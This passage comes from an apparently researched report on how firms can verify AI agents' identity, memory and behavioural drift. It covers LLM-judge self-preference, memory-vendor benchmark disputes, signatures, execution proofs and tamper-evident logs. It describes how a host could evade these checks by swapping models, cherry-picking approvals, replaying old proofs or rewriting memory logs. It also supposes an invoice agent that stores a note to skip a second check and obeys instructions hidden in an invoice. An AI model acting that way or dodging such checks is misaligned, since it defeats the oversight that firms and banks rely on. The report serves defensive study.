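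Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and programming. Stronger models preferred their own answers, often because those answers were better, but models still tended to favour their own answers when those were wrong. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, trained models to better recognise their own summaries of news articles, and found that their preference for those summaries grew with the ability. Earlier evidence, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), was less clear. GPT-4 favoured itself by about 10% and Claude-v1 by about 25%, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers thought their data too limited to settle the matter.

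None of these experiments measured drift, and the effect on a drift score is uncertain. If the same model wrote the January and June answers, a judge's liking for its style would mostly cancel out. If the host switched the agent to the judge's own model between those dates, the judge might well rate the change as an improvement. Using a judge from a different developer, as in Letta's tests, reduces this risk at little cost.

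### Zep and Mem0

Memory providers have publicly tested each other's systems for factual recall, though not for drift. In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) compared their company's product with its competitors on LoCoMo, a benchmark in which a system processes long conversations and then answers questions about them. A language model marks the answers. They reported a score of 65.99% for Zep, one of those competitors.

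Zep claimed a score of 84%. Mem0 objected that Zep had included a category of questions that is normally left out, and recalculated the score as 58.44%. Winks's *Zep vs Mem0* treats this as the core of the dispute. Zep then admitted a calculation error in *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* and revised its score to 75.14%, still well above Mem0's. It also accused Mem0 of setting up Zep's software wrongly. Mem0 had labelled both speakers in each conversation as the user, so Zep's software may have treated them as one person whose identity kept changing. Mem0 had also put dates in the message text instead of the field meant for them. Anyone unfamiliar with a competitor's product could make such mistakes.

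The companies have since published new versions and scores. Another vendor, Memori Labs, has published a comparison in which its own product comes first, with 81.95%.

| Publisher of the comparison | Zep's LoCoMo score | Mem0's LoCoMo score |
|---|---|---|
| Chhikara and colleagues (Mem0), April 2025 | 65.99% | about 68% |
| Zep, 2025, after its correction | 75.14% | about 68% |
| Mem0, April 2026 | 80.32%, or up to 83% | 91.6% |
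| Zep, 2026 | 94.7% | 91.6% |
| Memori Labs | 79.09% | 62.47% |

Each publisher's table puts its own product first. Both companies improved their software between 2025 and 2026, which explains part of the spread in scores. Both also report some results that favour the other. Zep puts Mem0 ahead by 90.4% to 90.2% on another benchmark, LongMemEval, and Mem0 concedes that Zep leads on an older test and passes less text to the model.

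Mem0 attributes the disagreement to differences in the model that answers, the model that judges and any extra sorting of the retrieved memories, and doubts that anyone committed fraud. This is plausible, since small choices change the score. Hebb Mind's *LoCoMo*, by the developers of another memory system, reports that their system scored 73.8% with their own judge and 77.9% with Mem0's judging prompt. The developers also could not reproduce Mem0's 91.6% from its public test code.

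The benchmark also has faults. Penfield Labs found in *We audited LoCoMo* that 6.4% of the answer key was wrong and that the judge accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. A system that answered every question correctly should therefore score about 93.6% under a strict judge. Zep's 94.7% is higher, which suggests at least some of its marks came from a lenient judge or from matching errors in the key.

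Outsiders know all this because LoCoMo is public and the companies had a reason to check each other's results. Nobody has a similar reason to check the invoice agent's drift score, and a competitor who wanted to try would not have access to the firm's private records.

### Faults that nobody wanted to hide

A company can miss a change in its own product even when it has strong reasons to find it, as Anthropic did. Between August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses too often.

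Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* acknowledges that the company's own evaluations did not capture the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The company had little reason to hide the faults, since it was losing goodwill while they lasted, but its tests were measuring something other than what users had noticed.

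It happened again in 2026, for different reasons, when users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained about its quality for about six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three unrelated product changes were responsible, each affecting different users at different times. One reduced how much effort the agent put into reasoning. Another affected what it remembered within a session. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this change, made on 26 March, was meant to clear older reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software then cleared it on every turn, and Claude seemed "forgetful and repetitive".

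Anthropic says in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that it could immediately confirm that its API, through which other companies' software uses the model, was unaffected. That was true, but the faults were in the software around the model. The invoice agent's supplier could make the same kind of mistake by confirming that every stored memory is intact when the fault is in how its software selects memories.

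### The case for letting the provider score

A provider's score still has advantages. The provider sees every change to the memory as it happens and can calculate a score after each session at almost no cost. An outside auditor would probably check only a few times a year and would need access to private records. If an attacker planted a false memory, only the provider would be likely to notice within a day.

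Reputation also gives providers some reason to be honest. Zep publicly corrected its own figure. AutoMem, another memory vendor, withdrew a score of 100% on one part of LoCoMo after finding that faulty test code had produced it. But reputation works best when customers can find out that a number was wrong, and both corrections concerned a public benchmark.

Open code also helps, because a firm can use it to check a formula and repeat a calculation. Zep, for example, publishes test software that customers can run on their own cases, and warns that good results are only a first step before testing the whole agent. But a firm cannot tell from the code alone whether the provider's servers run the published version or whether the input data are complete.

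A relying party should therefore treat high and low scores differently. A provider that reports a lot of drift is reporting against its interest, so the firm should investigate promptly, though the warning may be a false alarm. A low score adds little to the firm's confidence, because the provider would like to publish one whether or not the agent had drifted. For the invoice agent, the firm could sensibly pause payments after a high score, but it should not use a low score as a reason to extend the agent's approval.

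### What disclosure would cure

The usual first remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), argues that for AI agents this "fails to resolve the underlying problem". Disclosure helps only people who have the time and skill to assess it and an alternative if they dislike what they learn. Users often cannot see which options an agent rejected, so they cannot judge how much a disclosed interest affected its choice.

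The brief is mainly about agents that steer consumers towards a company's own products, such as a travel-booking agent that picks a more expensive partner hotel. It proposes a legal duty of loyalty for companies that develop and deploy agents, starting in fields such as health care and finance. These companies would have to disclose commercial ties, avoid steering users against their interests, use the data they collect only for the user's task unless the user agrees otherwise, and get consent before certain high-stakes actions.

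If the law extended a duty of this kind to memory providers, a customer would have a claim against a provider that deliberately skewed its scores. The duty would do little about honest mistakes. It would also be owed to the agent's user, who may not be the party relying on the scores. For example, a supplier deciding whether to accept orders from another firm's purchasing agent has no contract with that agent's memory provider, which would owe its loyalty to the purchasing firm.

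Disclosure would help most with the choice of baseline, metric and threshold. If the provider publishes these before it measures anything, and then reports every reading, it can't present the lowest of ten readings as if it were the only one. Disclosure after the measurements would also help. A reader who knew that 0.12 was the lowest of ten readings with a standard deviation of 0.05 could correct it by adding 0.08, the expected gap between the lowest reading and the average. But the reader would have to trust the provider that there were only ten.

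Disclosure is a weaker remedy for the commercial conflict. A firm that knows its supplier profits from low scores will discount them, but it can't know by how much. Where the provider may have caused the drift, a dated list of its software changes would be more useful, because the firm could compare those dates with the date of the first odd payment. The list would include only changes the provider knew about, so it would have shown Anthropic's change of 26 March but not the bug in it.

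Disclosure still leaves the provider in control of the evidence. Any statement about what the memory contained in January relies on the provider's own record. To check it, the firm would need evidence from that month that the provider could not have changed since, such as the firm's own copy of the memory or a hash of it held by a third party.

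## Proving which agent produced an action

When a firm finds an odd payment, it has to establish whether its own agent made it before asking whether the agent has changed. The usual tool is a digital signature. The agent's owner creates a pair of linked numbers, a secret private key and a public key that anyone may have. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature made with the private key, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the private key.

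### Signing a random challenge

In the simplest proof, the relying party (here the firm's bank) generates a long random number and sends it to the agent. The agent's software signs the number with the private key and sends back the signature. The bank then checks the signature using the public key it has on file. Because the number is new each time, an eavesdropper who recorded an earlier exchange cannot reuse the old signature.

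A correct answer shows that something with access to the private key responded to this challenge, but it proves nothing about earlier events. The June payment can be tied to the key only if the agent's software signed the payment instruction, including the amount, recipient and date, and the bank kept that signature.

Even when a payment has a valid signature, the language model may have had no part in it. Ordinary software does the signing, and the key usually sits in a file or a key-storage service that the host controls. The host can sign a payment without involving the model, replace the model and keep the key, or run a hundred copies of the agent on the same key. The bank cannot tell the resulting payments from those made by the agent the firm approved.

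### Who holds the key

*The Agent Record* (2026) has unusually detailed rules on agents' keys. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft has no official standing, but one registry already uses its design to keep records for a community of more than 600 agents.

The agent binds a key to a name by signing a short text that contains both. This stops anyone from registering a public key without the matching private key. The registry logs every replacement ("rotation") or cancellation ("revocation") of a key, and outside witnesses countersign the log. A verifier can therefore tell whether a logged signature came before or after a revocation. The timing of a signature outside the log is less certain, since someone who has stolen the key can write any date on it.

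The registry must also record who holds each key. The options include the agent itself, the platform that runs it, a hardware security device, and a group in which a certain number of holders must cooperate. Verification software must show this entry next to the result of every signature check, so the bank might see that a signature is valid and that the agent's platform holds the key. The draft has no procedure for checking that the entry is true. A "self-held" entry is especially doubtful for an agent on someone else's computer, because the host can probably read whatever the agent can.

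An owner who loses every key can recover the agent's identity only through an arrangement logged before the loss, such as a spare key kept offline or a signed statement naming a successor. Without one, the registry must not attach a new key to the old name as if the identity were unbroken, because the request alone does not show whether the sender is the owner or an impostor. An administrator may still restore the account but must record this as an administrative decision.

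Theft is harder to deal with because, until someone revokes the stolen key, the thief's signatures look exactly like the agent's. According to the IETF draft, this period can be shortened but not eliminated. If a thief copied the invoice agent's key on 3 June and the firm revoked it on 10 June, every payment signed that week would be in doubt, including the genuine ones.

The verifier also needs the right public key. Two outside reviewers of the project's verification software each found a case where the software checked a signature against a key supplied in the same file. A forger could invent an agent's history, sign it with a new key and include the matching public key, and the check would pass. The draft now requires the verifier to get the registry's or a witness's public key by a separate route. The firm could do this by getting the registry's key directly when it approves the agent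 in January and keeping it for later checks.

These rules make it harder for a host to deny responsibility, though they don't stop it from directing the agent however it likes. If the record shows that only the supplier had the key, the supplier is responsible for the June payment whether its model or one of its engineers made it. That may be enough for a claim against the supplier, but the firm still won't know whether to worry about the model or the engineers.

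### Agent cards and credentials

An agent card is a file in which an agent's operator lists its name, its network address and what it can do. Agents use these cards to find each other under A2A, a messaging protocol from Google. Otsuka and colleagues note that A2A's signatures show only that nobody has changed the card since the operator signed it. An operator can still sign a card that contains false claims. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security company Trustwave in which a malicious agent, without needing to fake its identity, used its card to win tasks that other agents were handing out.

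A verifiable credential is stronger because a third party, the issuer, checks a claim and signs it. In the system that Xu and colleagues propose, the issuer asks the agent's owner to confirm that the agent is theirs, calls each tool the agent claims to have and runs a benchmark. To check the model, the issuer sends a fresh prompt and looks for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's text. This check works only if the model has one.

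A credential's reliability depends on how carefully the issuer tests the agent, and it describes the agent only on the day of the test. A host could use the expensive model to answer the issuer's prompts and switch to a cheap one the next morning. The benchmark score in the sample credential combines results on planning, online shopping and similar tasks, so the firm could learn little from it about how the agent handles a doubtful invoice.

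*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate that stops working when the agent's tools change. The certificate contains a hash of the agent's full tool list, which includes a hash of each tool's code. At every request, software hashes the current list. If the result differs from the hash in the certificate, the software refuses access until a person or organisation authorises the new set of tools. The check takes about a tenth of a millisecond. For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description, so the tool's maker can change the code without the check detecting it.

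Zhou leaves memory out of the hash because memory changes constantly and each change would invalidate the certificate. This is sensible for access control, but it means the invoice agent could store its note about skipping the second check and its certificate would still be valid.

### Checking the agent's current state

AgentDID tries to fill part of this gap with checks when two agents interact. Each agent has an identifier on a blockchain and two pairs of keys, one for everyday signing and one for changing the identity record, so a thief who steals the everyday key cannot take over the identity. After a signed random challenge, the verifying agent runs a "readiness probe". In one example, the other agent must summarise a new piece of text, look up the date and compute a hash of the text before a deadline. Success shows that the agent is online, a model is answering, and its date and hashing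 tools work.

The other check compares the two agents' copies of the conversation so far. Each agent hashes its own copy, and the agent under test signs its hash and sends it to the other. A mismatch may mean that the agent under test has lost its context, for example because the host restarted it.

Xu and colleagues ran the whole procedure with up to 50 pairs of agents at once. It took about 13.5 seconds. The identity check and the probe each took about 6.5 seconds, and the conversation check took less than one. Most of the identity check was spent waiting for the blockchain. This delay is acceptable before a large payment but would be a nuisance before every message. The researchers estimate that registering an agent would cost 88 cents.

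They also give a proof that an attacker has almost no chance of faking either check. According to the proof, faking the conversation check would require forging a signature or finding two conversations with the same hash. But their threat model lets the attacker control the agent, and therefore its key. The agent's software could hash and sign an exact copy of the conversation but give the model something else to read, which requires no forgery. The check is therefore good at catching accidents but weak against a dishonest host.

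The invoice agent would still pass in June because it is online, its tools work, and its copy of the conversation matches the other party's. The harmful note is in its private memory, which the other party has no copy of.

### VET and the dishonest host

In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) at the University of Oxford assume that the host is the attacker. They cite developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and others who allegedly manipulated an agent's output to advertise crypto tokens. VET, short for Verifiable Execution Traces, is meant to let outsiders check an agent's output without trusting whoever runs it.

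The host in their threat model can swap the model, alter its inputs, invent outputs, and withhold or delay outputs it dislikes. It cannot break standard cryptography or corrupt the outside services the agent uses. The party checking the output follows the rules but may try to learn private information, so a proof should not reveal the host's passwords or private prompts.

VET treats an agent as a core (the language model) and a set of tools. At each step, the core reads the transcript so far and produces text and tool requests. The software then adds the tools' answers to the transcript. The whole sequence is an execution trace. An output counts as authentic if it appears in a valid trace, either as the model's text or as something the model sent to a tool, such as a payment instruction.

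The relying party needs to know what a valid trace looks like for this particular agent. That is the purpose of the Agent Identity Document, or AID. For the core and for every tool, it states what the component is and how to check its proofs. A sample AID gives the exact version of the model, its web address, hashes of the code that writes requests and reads responses, and the public key needed for verification. The agent's identifier is a hash of the whole document:

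ID = Hash(AID)

A new model version or an extra tool produces a new identifier. If the firm had stored the identifier in January, it could reject any later proof that relied on a different set-up. But the sample AIDs, like Zhou's certificate, have no entry for stored memory. A developer could list the memory service as a tool. Every retrieval would then come with a proof of what the service returned, but someone might have altered the memory before it was retrieved.

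To verify an output, the relying party checks the proof for each step and then checks that the steps fit together. For example, a price returned by one tool must be the price that appears in the next request to the model. If all the steps fit, a false output must include at least one forged proof. With n steps, and a chance of at most p of forging any one of them, the overall risk has a simple upper limit:

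P(accepting a false output) ≤ n × p

With 50 steps and a one-in-a-trillion chance of failure for each, the chance that any step's proof fails is at most one in 20 billion. In practice, the assumptions behind each proof matter far more than this figure. The combined proof holds only against attackers that every part can withstand. If the payment tool's proof relies on a particular chip, someone who can break that chip can forge payments, however strong the model's proof is.

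### Three kinds of proof

Most agents reach their model through a company's web interface, or API, over an encrypted connection. The host's record of that connection proves little, because the host could have written both sides of it. In a notarised web transcript, or "web proof", the host and a notary run the connection jointly. Neither can complete it alone, but only the host sees the text. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript, and the host can show the relevant parts to a verifier while hiding its passwords. The API company does not have to change anything.

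A host and a notary can collude to invent a conversation, so the relying party has to find out who runs the notary. The Ethereum Foundation has offered a public notary, but a host can set up its own. Grigor and colleagues suggest dividing the notary's role among several organisations or running the notary inside protected hardware.

Trusted hardware is a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running inside. If the host runs an open model on its own machines, the protected area can contain the model itself. If the model is behind an API, the protected area can act as a proxy that relays messages and signs a record of them, but it then has access to all the text, including passwords. Researchers have extracted secret keys from such chips. Attackers with physical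 access to a machine have also broken hardware attestation, and hosts often have that access.

A cryptographic proof of computation relies on neither a notary nor a chip. The prover turns the computation into a large set of equations and produces a short proof that they hold, which the verifier can check quickly. Producing the proof is slow, however. Grigor and colleagues cite about 15 seconds per output for LeNet-5, an old image-recognition network with 61,000 parameters, and say the method works only for small or medium-sized networks. Zhou gives a more hopeful figure of about 120 seconds for a seven-billion-parameter model using a system called BAID, but did not re-run the test. Even if that figure is right, two minutes per proof would suit an occasional large payment better than routine work.

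| Kind of proof | What it shows | Whom the relying party must trust | Time compared with no proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web proof | This web service gave this response to this request | The notary and the web service | 2 to 5 times |
| Trusted hardware running the model | This program produced this output | The chip's maker and design | 1 to 1.3 times |
| Trusted hardware as a proxy | This web service gave this response to this request | The chip's maker and design, and the web service | About the same |
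| Cryptographic proof | This computation has this result | The mathematics and the software that applies it | 100 to 10,000 times |

The times are Grigor and colleagues' estimates. They also considered having several computers repeat each computation and compare results, but this multiplies the computing needed to run a large model and fails if the model's output varies between runs.

### What the proofs cost in practice

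The VET team timed short exchanges with five models, in which the host sent 500 bytes and received about 1,000. The times below are in seconds per message.

| Model | No proof | Hardware proxy | Web proof, 1st message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
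| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

They describe the slowdown from web proofs as typically less than threefold. This holds for the first message, where the slowdown ranges from 1.2 to 1.8 times across the models. By the 32nd message, it exceeds threefold for four of the five models, and the fastest model takes almost eight times as long as it does without a proof. Over a whole 32-message session with Claude Haiku 4.5, the slowdown averages about 2.4 times. It grows because each request repeats the conversation so far, and the notary has to process all of it again. Replacing older messages with a summary would reduce the slowdown.

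Agents with stored memory would be harder to verify this way because they send more data to the model. An OpenClaw file at its 20,000-character limit is about 20 kilobytes, and an agent can send several on every turn. The public notary accepted only 4 kilobytes of outgoing data per session. The team's own notaries accepted 64 kilobytes, and three full files would use about 60 of them. A real invoice agent would therefore probably be slower than the table suggests, and might need a notary with a higher limit.

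The team also built a trading agent called VeriTrade as a working example. It collects cryptocurrency prices from CoinGecko and odds from the prediction market Polymarket, asks Claude Haiku 4.5 what to trade, and places the order on an exchange. A hardware proxy is enough for the market data because they are public. The requests to Claude contain a secret key and perhaps private prompts, so the team used web proofs for them, which raised the average decision time from 4.2 to 5.8 seconds. Each trade comes with its trace, so anyone can check that the declared agent decided on it. The extra 1.6 seconds hardly matters to an agent that trades periodically, and would matter even less to one that pays invoices. The trial tested speed and feasibility, but not whether a determined host could cheat.

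### What a valid proof leaves open

VET assumes that the outside services are honest and work properly. A web proof shows that Anthropic's server returned a particular answer, but not which model produced it or whether that model was working normally. During the faults of August and September 2025, when some requests to Claude went to the wrong servers, every web proof would still have been valid. Detecting such changes requires statistical tests of the answers.

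The host also decides which outputs anyone sees. Suppose the invoice agent would approve a certain doubtful bill one time in ten. A host that wants the bill paid can ask 20 times and submit one approval. The chance of getting at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

and the proof that comes with it is genuine. This is the same trick as publishing the lowest of ten drift readings. If the notary or the API company reported how many requests the host had made, the extra attempts would show, but VET does not require such a count. The host can also delay an output until it is useless, or withhold it altogether.

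A host could also reuse an old VET proof, because nothing in the proof shows that it is recent. For example, the host could present a genuine approval from January again in June. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding timestamps or public random numbers. The random challenge used for signatures would also work if the request to the model had to include the relying party's random number.

The VET paper acknowledges most of these limits and says that VET authenticates an agent's outputs but does not yet make the agent independent of its host. For the firm, the more important limit is that an authentic output can still be a bad one. If the agent's memory contains the note about skipping the second check, VET can prove that the approved model read the note and paid the bill.

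### Chains of agents

A payment may pass through several agents. One might read the invoice, another compare it with the order and a third send the money. Zhou argues that one unverifiable agent in such a chain breaks verification for every agent after it.

An agent is verifiable if someone can show, through trusted hardware, a cryptographic proof or rerunning the model, that its declared model produced its output from the recorded input. Suppose a person gives an instruction to the first of ten agents in a chain, and the last agent makes a payment. If agent 3 is unverifiable, it may have run any model and passed on anything. Perfect proofs for agents 4 to 10 would show that each correctly processed what it received, but what they received may be false, so the proofs do not connect the payment to the original instruction. A missing record of a message between two agents has the same effect.

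The reasoning is sound, but it concerns where a result came from rather than whether it is right. Even if nobody can verify the agent that reads the invoice, the next agent can catch a false reading by comparing the amount and the bank account with the firm's own order. An unverifiable agent does more damage when its output is hard to check independently, as with an opinion that a new supplier looks trustworthy.

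Zhou also accepts that a human check, hardware attestation or running the step twice can restart verification after a weak link. These remedies differ in quality. Someone who approves hundreds of bills a day may barely look at them, and two runs of the same model can easily make the same mistake.

The theorem assumes that the people, firms and certificate issuers in the chain are not compromised. If a criminal takes over the account of the manager who gives the first instruction, the payment is fraudulent even though every later link can be verified. A verified agent can also obey a hostile instruction hidden in an invoice, and its output will still pass verification because the declared model produced it. Zhou's records would help an investigator trace such an attack afterwards but would not prevent it.

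Running a model again is useful only if it answers similarly each time. Zhou tested nine models at a setting that minimises randomness and measured the fraction of characters that matched, position by position, between repeated answers. The average ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. The measure is harsh because one extra word near the start shifts everything after it. Zhou sets a pass mark of only 0.10 for prose, but answers from different companies' models matched by 0.114 on average, so a substituted model could often pass. Zhou later derives a stricter mark of 0.146, which would catch more substitutes but also reject more honest agents.

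Zhou therefore recommends using consistent models in the middle of a chain and erratic ones only at the end, where no other agent depends on them. This advice is questionable for payments, because the agent at the end often sends the money. Computing overhead is another problem. Zhou's checks added less than 0.02% to the running time of a five-agent test, but that figure covers certificates and signed records. It cannot include running the models again, because by Zhou's own argument, re-running an agent's work takes at least as much computation as doing it the first time.

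### Where the standards stand

A relying party cannot yet ask a supplier to follow an established standard for any of this. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still gathering views. In its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks what information an agent's identity should include, whether that information should be fixed or change with each task, what counts as strong authentication, and how to issue, update and revoke keys. The draft is dated 5 February, and NIST (2026) took comments on it until 2 April.

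Identiverse's conference session description, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses and describes a project to demonstrate the technology as "planned". By June 2026, NIST had published a summary of the comments and intended to release further material in stages, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST had not issued instructions that a firm could follow.

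The IETF's work is also at an early stage. An April 2026 survey by Otsuka and colleagues describes AIMS, a draft that combines existing standards into one design for agents. AIMS was an individual's submission to a working group, and its security sections were still marked "to do". *The Agent Record* is newer but no more official. It expires on 13 February 2027 unless someone updates or replaces it, and by August 2026 nobody outside the project had built a working verifier from its text.

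SPIFFE, the most mature option in their survey, gives each running program a short-lived certificate after checking where and how it is running. OAuth, the common standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf, works when a person delegates to one agent but has no good way to follow authority through a chain of agents. The invoice agent's supplier could adopt both today and also sign every payment instruction. The bank would then know which program sent the June payment and who had authorised it, but neither standard would link that program to the model, instructions and tools that the firm tested in January.

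## Proving that memory and history have not been altered

To explain the odd payment in June, the firm needs to know what its agent had in memory at the time. The memory provider can send a file, but the firm can't tell by reading it whether someone has edited it since. Other fields have dealt with this problem for decades. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording agents' runs, traces the usual solution to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents and to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

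### A log of four events

Suppose the invoice agent's memory log contains four events. The provider's software hashes event 1. For each later event, it joins the new entry to the previous event's hash and hashes the two together:

h1 = H(event 1)

h2 = H(event 2, h1)

h3 = H(event 3, h2)

h4 = H(event 4, h3)

H is the hash function, and the result is a hash chain. Each hash depends on everything before it, so h4 is a fingerprint of the whole log.

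After the June payment, an engineer at the provider changes event 2 to read "need a second check". The hashes below are invented and have four characters instead of the 64 produced by SHA-256, a common hash function.

| Event | Entry | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 14 January | Supplier A has a new phone number | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2, 9 March | Supplier B's invoices need no second check | b204 | 58d9 |
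| 3, 2 April | Supplier C sends one invoice a month | 3fa8 | e61b |
| 4, 20 May | Staff want payments to go out on Fridays | 91d6 | 0c7a |

If the engineer changes only the text, event 2 no longer matches its stored hash. If he replaces that hash too, event 3 fails the same check, because its hash includes the old one. But he can also recalculate the hashes of events 3 and 4 in a fraction of a second. The new log is then as consistent as the original, and someone who receives only the new log has nothing to compare it with.

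*BioFirewall* (2026), a system for screening AI agents' genome designs for biosecurity risks, has this weakness, as its documentation states. One administrator controls both the log and the software that checks it, so the chain reveals accidental damage and tampering by people without privileged access, but not a rewrite by the administrator. Mixing a secret key into the hashes would stop an intruder who lacks the key, but not a provider who has it. Cutting off the end of a log is even easier than rewriting it. If the provider deletes events 3 and 4, events 1 and 2 still form a valid chain.

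### The Merkle tree and its root

A Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left:

left = H(h1, h2)

right = H(h3, h4)

root = H(left, right)

Real systems also mark event hashes and pair hashes differently, so that nobody can pass one off as the other. Like h4, the root changes if anyone alters any event. The advantage of a tree is its short proofs. To prove that event 2 is in the log, the provider supplies its text, h1 and "right". The verifier calculates h2, then "left", then the root, without seeing the other three entries. This "inclusion proof" needs roughly eight hashes for a log of 150 events, about what the invoice agent would produce by June. *Right to History* (2026) cites a result by Crosby and Wallach that 3 kilobytes of proof are enough for 80 million events.

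A "consistency proof" shows that a log has only grown. Suppose an outsider kept the root from mid-March, when the log had two events and its root was the value "left". In June the provider supplies "right" and the new root, and the outsider checks that H(left, right) gives the new root. If the engineer has edited event 2, the new root was computed from a different left value, and the provider can't feasibly find a value of "right" that gives the new root when combined with the old "left". The outsider only has to keep one hash and never sees the agent's memories.

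The provider signs each root together with the number of events and the time, and this signed statement is called a checkpoint. The provider can still rewrite the log and sign the new root, but anyone who kept the earlier checkpoint can then use the two signatures to show that the provider vouched for two incompatible histories.

### Witnesses

The firm could collect checkpoints itself, but the provider might show one log to the firm and another to its auditor. *NovaFabric* credits Certificate Transparency with identifying this risk, known as a split view. Certificate Transparency's designers wanted users to compare the checkpoints they had received but left the mechanism for later work. Syta and colleagues supplied a mechanism in which independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before users accept it.

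*The Agent Record*, the IETF draft that also sets rules for agents' keys, applies this idea to AI agents. A registry keeps the logs and, in the working version, issues a checkpoint every five minutes. A witness, which is independent of the registry, countersigns the log's state so that later rewriting can be detected. It fetches the latest checkpoint, checks the registry's signature, and verifies a consistency proof between that checkpoint and the last one it saw. If the proof holds, the witness signs the root and publishes its signature where the registry cannot write.

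Once a witness has signed a root that covers event 2, the engineer can't edit the event without breaking the next consistency proof. He could still alter it in the few minutes before the first checkpoint. The checkpoints also date each entry to within five minutes. If the provider invents a reassuring entry in June and dates it January, the first checkpoint to include it will be from June.

On its first visit to a log, a witness has no earlier root to compare, so its signature shows only that the registry signed the current one. A registry that had just rewritten its log would sign too, and could create a "first visit" by renaming the log. The draft therefore gives a first-visit signature no weight as corroboration. Verification software must treat a witness's refusal as evidence against the checkpoint, even though the record of it repeats the checkpoint's values and looks much like a countersignature.

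Only someone who has an earlier root can detect a rewrite from the arithmetic, and a relying party new to the agent usually has none. If it relies on a single dishonest witness, it may accept a false history. The draft is therefore too optimistic in saying that a rewrite is detectable unless every witness colludes, and that even then the arithmetic would not work out. The firm would do better to choose several witnesses with no ties to its supplier and to keep its own copy of the January checkpoint.

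### Sealing a memory file

The agent's software hashes the memory file and records the hash in the registry's log. The draft calls this record a seal. The registry does not store the memory itself. At the start of the next session, the software hashes the file again and compares the result with the seal. An auditor who receives the file can do the same. A match proves that the file is identical to the one that was sealed. The agent's key can also sign the seal, though this adds little if the host holds the key. An unsigned seal shows only that someone with the agent's registry login made it, and must carry a label saying so.

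If the provider has deleted the March version of the memory, the firm can use the seal to prove that it existed but not what it contained. A mismatch between a seal and the file also doesn't show which entry changed. The agents in the February study edited their files about twice a session, so the software would have to make a new seal after each session or ordinary edits would look like tampering. The check at the start of a session would catch an intruder who changed the file overnight. A provider with the agent's login could seal the altered file, but the log would then contain a seal from a time when the agent wasn't running, which an auditor could question.

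Separating the registry from the memory store removes one of the conflicts of interest in a service like Cathedral, which scores the memory it keeps. The draft also forbids a registry from turning attestations, here the signed statements agents make about each other, into a single reputation score. An agent that disagrees with a statement can log a dispute, which must state the condition for withdrawing it. The original statement stays in the log.

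### Four verdicts

An agent's owner can export its record as a file that a relying party checks offline. The checking software must report one of four results.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Witnessed | All proofs hold, and a witness that the relying party chose in advance has confirmed continuity from an earlier checkpoint |
| Consistent-unwitnessed | All proofs hold with a registry key that the relying party supplied, but there is no countersignature from a chosen witness |
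| Unanchored | All proofs hold, but every key came from the file under test |
| Diverged | A proof fails, a key differs from the expected one, a witness refused the checkpoint, or a witness's copy conflicts with the registry's |

Version 00 of the IETF draft had no "unanchored" verdict, so a forged history that came with its own public key could have received "consistent-unwitnessed". After two outsiders reviewed its software, the project added the verdict and a rule that at least one key must reach the verifier by a separate route.

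The project deserves credit for publishing its faults, but two outside reviewers each found a fault within a day. One read the software and the other ran it. The project then found the same mistake, trusting a key from the file under test, in the default command in its own instructions. It also found an arithmetic bug that let a forger fake both kinds of proof, with negligible effort, for a log with a stated size above about 4.3 billion events.

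### Who runs the registry

*The Agent Record* is listed on its IETF page as an individual draft that belongs to none of the IETF's publication streams. The latest version, 01, is dated 12 August 2026. For a first stable version, the project requires two outside teams to build verifiers from the text alone and reach identical verdicts on a fixed set of cases. The draft had not yet passed this test in August. The figure of more than 600 agents comes from the project itself.

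The registry belongs to 1F916, an online forum for AI agents. Agents can register without an email address or a human's involvement, so 600 agents could have far fewer owners. The forum runs on one hosted program and one database. A Claude agent maintains the code, and one human holds the domain, the hosting account, the credentials and a veto. The forum also gives each agent a karma total, apparently based on other agents' votes, which is allowed because the ban on reputation scores applies only to scores calculated from attestations.

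That person could presumably rewrite the database. The design accounts for this by treating the registry as untrusted, so most of the assurance comes from the witnesses. The draft does not name the witnesses or give their number.

### AIVS

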